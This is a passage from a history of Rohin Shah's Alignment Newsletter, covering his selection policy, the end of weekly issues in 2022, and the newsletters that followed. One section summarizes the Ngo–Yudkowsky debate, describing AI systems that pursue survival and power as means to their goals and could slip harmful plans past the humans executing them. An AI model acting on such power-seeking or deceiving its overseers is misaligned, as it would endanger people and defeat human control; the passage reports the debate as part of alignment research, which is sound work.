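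### Selection by Shah's own views

Longer summaries left room for fewer articles, just as more alignment research was coming out. By 2021, Shah chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He thought other researchers would pick quite a different set, especially of academic papers.

He traced this to a change in himself. At the time of the first retrospective he had worked in AI safety for a year and a half, and he thought everything had probably still felt confusing, with his views changing wildly every couple of months. In 2021 he still largely agreed with what he had said in a conversation in August 2019, but he doubted that he would have endorsed his year-old views at the time of that conversation. He now had a fairly firm framework and was filling in the details. He acknowledged that the newsletter had become a worse guide to what the field as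 a whole was doing, though he still thought it pretty good.

In 2019 Shah had wanted to include views he disagreed with, partly to avoid an information cascade. Choosing articles that fit one's own framework works against that aim. He had also expected the amount of content to limit the risk. By 2021 the newsletter covered fewer articles, explained them so fully that readers had less reason to read the originals, and again came mostly from one writer. Shah wrote that he still endorsed his 2019 discussion of the newsletter's impact, but its reasoning about information cascades had become less convincing.

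He continued to cover his opponents. In issue 171, from January 2022, he summarized a debate between Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose approach to AI safety he had opposed for years. He set out in four steps Yudkowsky's case for expecting catastrophe, followed by Ngo's objections and Yudkowsky's replies, and kept his own three main disagreements for the opinion section. He was evidently willing to include an article that disputed his answers if it addressed questions he thought important. He was most likely to leave out research that he could not follow or whose questions he did not find important, such as much of agent foundations.

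Shah warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He argued that this would be a mistake even for someone who deferred to him completely, because he often misjudged how important a piece of work was by his own standards. He also chose articles, especially the highlights, by how much other alignment researchers would gain from knowing about them. Steady progress on learning from human feedback, for example, might matter a great deal to the world and still not be worth most researchers' time to read about.

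A couple of respondents to his 2021 survey asked him to clarify his editorial policy, which had drifted, and he addressed this about a month later in issue 149. By then he worked at DeepMind, and he noted that the newsletter represented his personal views. In the discussion of that issue, he considered shortening some of the longest explanations. He would still write at length about bio anchors, but perhaps less about infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason under deep uncertainty. A reader proposed that he list the papers he wouldn't get round to and offer to publish good summaries that people sent in. This was close to the open system he had considered and set aside in 2019, and he replied that it might be worth trying.

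Shah recommended that busy readers either read only the highlights or ignore the weekly email and search the spreadsheet whenever they came across an interesting paper. He used the spreadsheet that way himself. Searching works well for papers he had covered, but when a search found nothing, readers could not tell whether he had judged the paper unimportant, found it too hard or never seen it. This would happen more often as he became more selective.

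## The end of weekly issues and what readers used afterwards, 2021 to 2026

Shah was still publishing weekly when he let the contributor program lapse, but issues soon became less frequent. Issue 145 came out on 9 April 2021, and the next four followed within about a month. Going by the dates in Shah's podcast feed, the next 22 took roughly 37 weeks, or one every 12 days, ending with issue 171 on 23 January 2022. Issue 172 came out more than five months later, on 5 July, and the last, issue 173, on 21 July.

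Shah does not seem to have announced that the newsletter had ended. Issue 173 was still the last one listed in his LessWrong index in November 2025 and the newest episode of the podcast in June 2026. His Effective Altruism Forum profile still described the newsletter in the present tense in May 2026, probably because he had not updated it.

### The last three issues

Issue 171 is an example of the summaries readers were about to lose. Its first highlight was the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky expected developers to keep improving AI until it either destroyed the world or gave somebody the means to stop careless people from destroying it. He argued that both outcomes require plans that foresee obstacles and find ways around them. Training selects for systems that can make such plans but does not determine what goals the plans serve, and a system can reach most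 goals more easily if it survives and gains power. Yudkowsky thought no proposed method would prevent the resulting catastrophe.

Ngo replied that less dangerous systems might be enough, such as an AI that helps with alignment research or one that states plans without carrying them out. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to help significantly with alignment research would almost certainly be dangerous already, and that a plan people don't understand can kill them even if they carry it out themselves. Shah agreed that this kind of planning was the frightening part. But he thought a system that only stated plans would have to be more intelligent to cause extinction, because it would have to get a harmful plan past the people executing it. He wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had said more about whether a safe AI could do better alignment research, which he suspected was a major source of their disagreement.

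The other highlight was a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano about whether AI progress will be sudden. Shah felt that they were mostly talking past each other, so he summarized each man's ideas separately and left out their attempts to answer one another. Readers of the original discussion had to separate the two sets of ideas themselves.

The next issue, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), contained no research. It had 12 notices, nine of them job advertisements. Shah said he should have told readers about these opportunities earlier, and he listed those whose deadlines had not yet passed. He apologized for the newsletter's hiatus, explaining that he had been really busy, was also "a bit tired of writing it" and lacked motivation. He intended to start again but could not promise to publish weekly.

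Shah did not mention his job. He had moved to DeepMind by May 2021, when the newsletter was still roughly weekly, and he may have found it harder there to spare the 15 hours that an issue had taken him as a student. This is a guess, and he might have grown tired enough of the newsletter to stop even if he had stayed at Berkeley.

Readers were evidently glad to see him back. Issue 172 was a page of job advertisements, yet its score of 54 from reader votes on LessWrong is the highest for any numbered issue since number 69 in 2019.

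Issue 173 was a normal one. Besides the Chinchilla paper, its highlights included DeepMind's report on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that beat the previous best results on 100 of 124 tasks. DeepMind had trained smaller versions on the same amount of data, so Shah could point out the effect of size alone. Greater size helped a lot in subjects such as medicine and the humanities, but had little effect, or even a negative one, in mathematics and logical reasoning. Both highlights came from DeepMind, where Shah worked, although an editor elsewhere might well have picked them too.

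### What Shah had promised

Shah had thought about how the newsletter should end long before it did. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he argued that a project should not run in "fits and starts" as its author's motivation rises and falls, or close solely because the author has stopped believing in it. At launch, he had privately committed to continuing for six months as long as most other people found the newsletter valuable, in case he stopped finding it valuable himself.

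By April 2019 he had replaced this with a rolling commitment, on the same condition, to write for at least another three months. He could decide to stop at any time, but he would then keep writing for three months and use that time to decide what should happen to the newsletter.

He kept the first promise, with 52 issues in the first year. The fortnightly issues of 2019 and the slower pace of late 2021 did not break the second, because he had never promised to be weekly. In the same retrospective he mentioned having fallen more than a week behind but declined to call it a mistake, because he valued being able to put more urgent work first. The gap of more than five months, however, seems to have broken the second promise. It was longer than the whole notice period, and his apology in July reads as if he had drifted away rather than announced a pause. He does not seem to have given notice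 after issue 173 either.

Shah may have dropped the commitment by then, since *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* does not mention it. But even if he still considered himself bound, the three months began only when he decided to stop, so he did not have to give notice as long as he intended to write another issue. In July 2022 he had decided to carry on.

A notice period might have led to a handover, though a difficult one. Few of the other writers were still active, and a successor could have taken over the script and mailing list but not Shah's view of alignment.

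Shah had also distinguished good reasons for a project to fail from bad ones. An alignment newsletter that fails because nobody wants to read it at least teaches people something, but if the author loses motivation, people don't learn whether such a newsletter can work and may still be warier of the next one. By his own account, lost motivation was part of why he stopped in 2022. But he had been worried about newsletters that fizzle out soon after launch, and his had lasted more than four years. He also admitted in 2019 that he could not point to any good outcome of his policy on commitment, although he still thought it had been right.

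### The newsletters that followed

Dan Hendrycks, who had written for Shah since 2018, started one alternative, the monthly ML Safety Newsletter, in 2021, before the long gap. In its first issue, *ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, he said he would cover empirical safety research in a form palatable to the wider machine learning community. Shah had a different audience, but the contents overlapped. Hendrycks included a benchmark on which larger models were more likely to repeat misinformation, apparently the one that Shah covered in issue 165.

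The ML Safety Newsletter is still published and has averaged about one issue every three months since it began. Alice Blair, who now writes it, posted issue 19 on 12 March 2026. The newsletter directory Reletter lists its schedule as "infrequently".

In 2022 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, began a weekly roundup of papers that might be new to safety researchers. To save effort, he linked to each paper, copied its abstract and sometimes added an opinion. He hoped that writing few summaries of his own would let him keep to the schedule, and he contrasted this with Shah's approach. Readers therefore didn't get the explanations that Shah had come to specialize in. The Alignment Forum's *Newsletters* page, by Multicore and Shah (2020), to which later posts have been added automatically or by readers' tagging, lists at least four editions. The first two have "week 1" and "week 2" in their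 titles, and the next two have only a number. The series does not seem to have lasted until 2026.

In October 2022 Apart Research, an organization that runs AI safety hackathons, launched the ML Safety Updates as a weekly podcast, video and newsletter. It had already been making four-to-six-minute videos for seven weeks. The updates were for people who wanted to follow the field and hear about openings in it, and they covered subjects that alignment forums often missed, such as cybersecurity and AI legislation. Apart argued in the launch announcement, *Newsletter for Alignment Research* (2022), that the existing newsletters either favored particular topics or had not kept up to date over the past year. It listed Shah's among them and noted that only three issues had come out in 2022.

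Apart's updates came closest to Shah's original weekly service but were short-lived. According to Reletter's *Apart Research*, the newsletter ran for 31 issues, the last in about 2023.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, started its own *AI Safety Newsletter* in 2023. The ninth ML Safety Newsletter, *Verifying large training runs*, introduced it to the center's technical readers as more frequent, written for a broader audience and not limited to technical papers. It has become the steadiest of the four and was still coming out every two weeks in late 2026, with issue 86 on 24 November. Its recent headlines are about the US midterm elections, lawsuits against AI companies and Anthropic's stock market debut, and it requires no technical background. A researcher who wanted to follow a neighboring subfield would find little of use in most issues.

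Several newer services are closer to what such a researcher needs. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) picks out the month's papers on the Alignment Forum. Alignment Research Feed offers a personalized list with summaries of a sentence or two. The Guardrail, a weekly digest, chose ten papers from the 664 it reviewed for the week of 19 January 2026 and ten from 731 the week before. In 2019, Shah advertised for help because he had a backlog of just over 100 articles. He had once hoped to summarize everything relevant for the spreadsheet. Nobody could do that now, so a digest is useful mainly because its editor leaves most papers out.

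### Whether stopping made it harder for others

Shah had worried that failed newsletters would put readers off subscribing to later ones. Apart wrote in its launch announcement that it might stop its updates, and that their past existence would then prevent anyone from making new ones. Founders may not start a newsletter if someone already appears to be meeting the need.

Shah's silence does not seem to have deterred others from starting newsletters. Pope and Apart both launched theirs within months of it, and Apart cited the shortage of up-to-date newsletters as a reason for its own. The Center for AI Safety followed the next year. Someone else may have held back because Shah had said he was returning, but there would be no record of a newsletter that was never started.

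There is less evidence about readers, partly because few comparable subscriber figures for the later newsletters are public. The votes for issue 172 suggest that Shah had lost little goodwill after five months away, and his mailing list had seen no mass departure by May 2022, in the middle of the gap. Neither fact shows whether those people would have trusted a stranger's newsletter, which is what his argument was about.

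The later record fits the simpler explanation that weekly summaries are too much work for a person or a small team to keep up for long. Shah tired of them after four years. Pope's lighter format and Apart's weekly updates did not last as long. The two newsletters still running in 2026 come out less than once a week, and one of them, the Center for AI Safety's fortnightly newsletter, has an organization and several writers behind it. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but all of them can be explained without assuming that readers lost patience with newsletters in general.

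Apart had promised to handle an ending better than Shah did. If it stopped, it would say so publicly and ask others to take over or, failing that, make the shutdown very public so that somebody could fill the gap. At least one reader later thought the newsletter might only be on hiatus, so if Apart did announce an ending, the news did not reach everybody.

### Signs of later use

Issue 172 advertised a survey from which Shah could have learned much of what he had wanted to know since 2019. An outside collaborator was running it with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, and asked people which resources had helped them most to learn about alignment or keep track of it. The organizers planned to use the answers to decide which resources to promote and what to produce more of. Unlike Shah's own surveys, this one let people compare the newsletter with the alternatives.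 However, respondents who came to it through issue 172 would be a sample biased in the newsletter's favor, since they had opened it after five months without an issue.

People also kept pointing to the spreadsheet. Apart recommended it to readers in October 2022, along with the podcast and the Chinese edition. That year, the compiler of a large dataset of alignment research added papers from the ML Safety Newsletter and wished that someone would keep its summaries in a spreadsheet like Shah's. This suggests that none of the newer newsletters had copied the format, but it does not establish that the dataset drew on Shah's own summaries.

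The podcast still had some listeners in 2026. Shah's recordings with Miles reached numbers 71 and 87 in Apple's British technology news chart that year, almost four years after the last episode. A show can probably enter the lower part of such a narrow chart with a small audience, and the ranking doesn't show whether the listeners were researchers.
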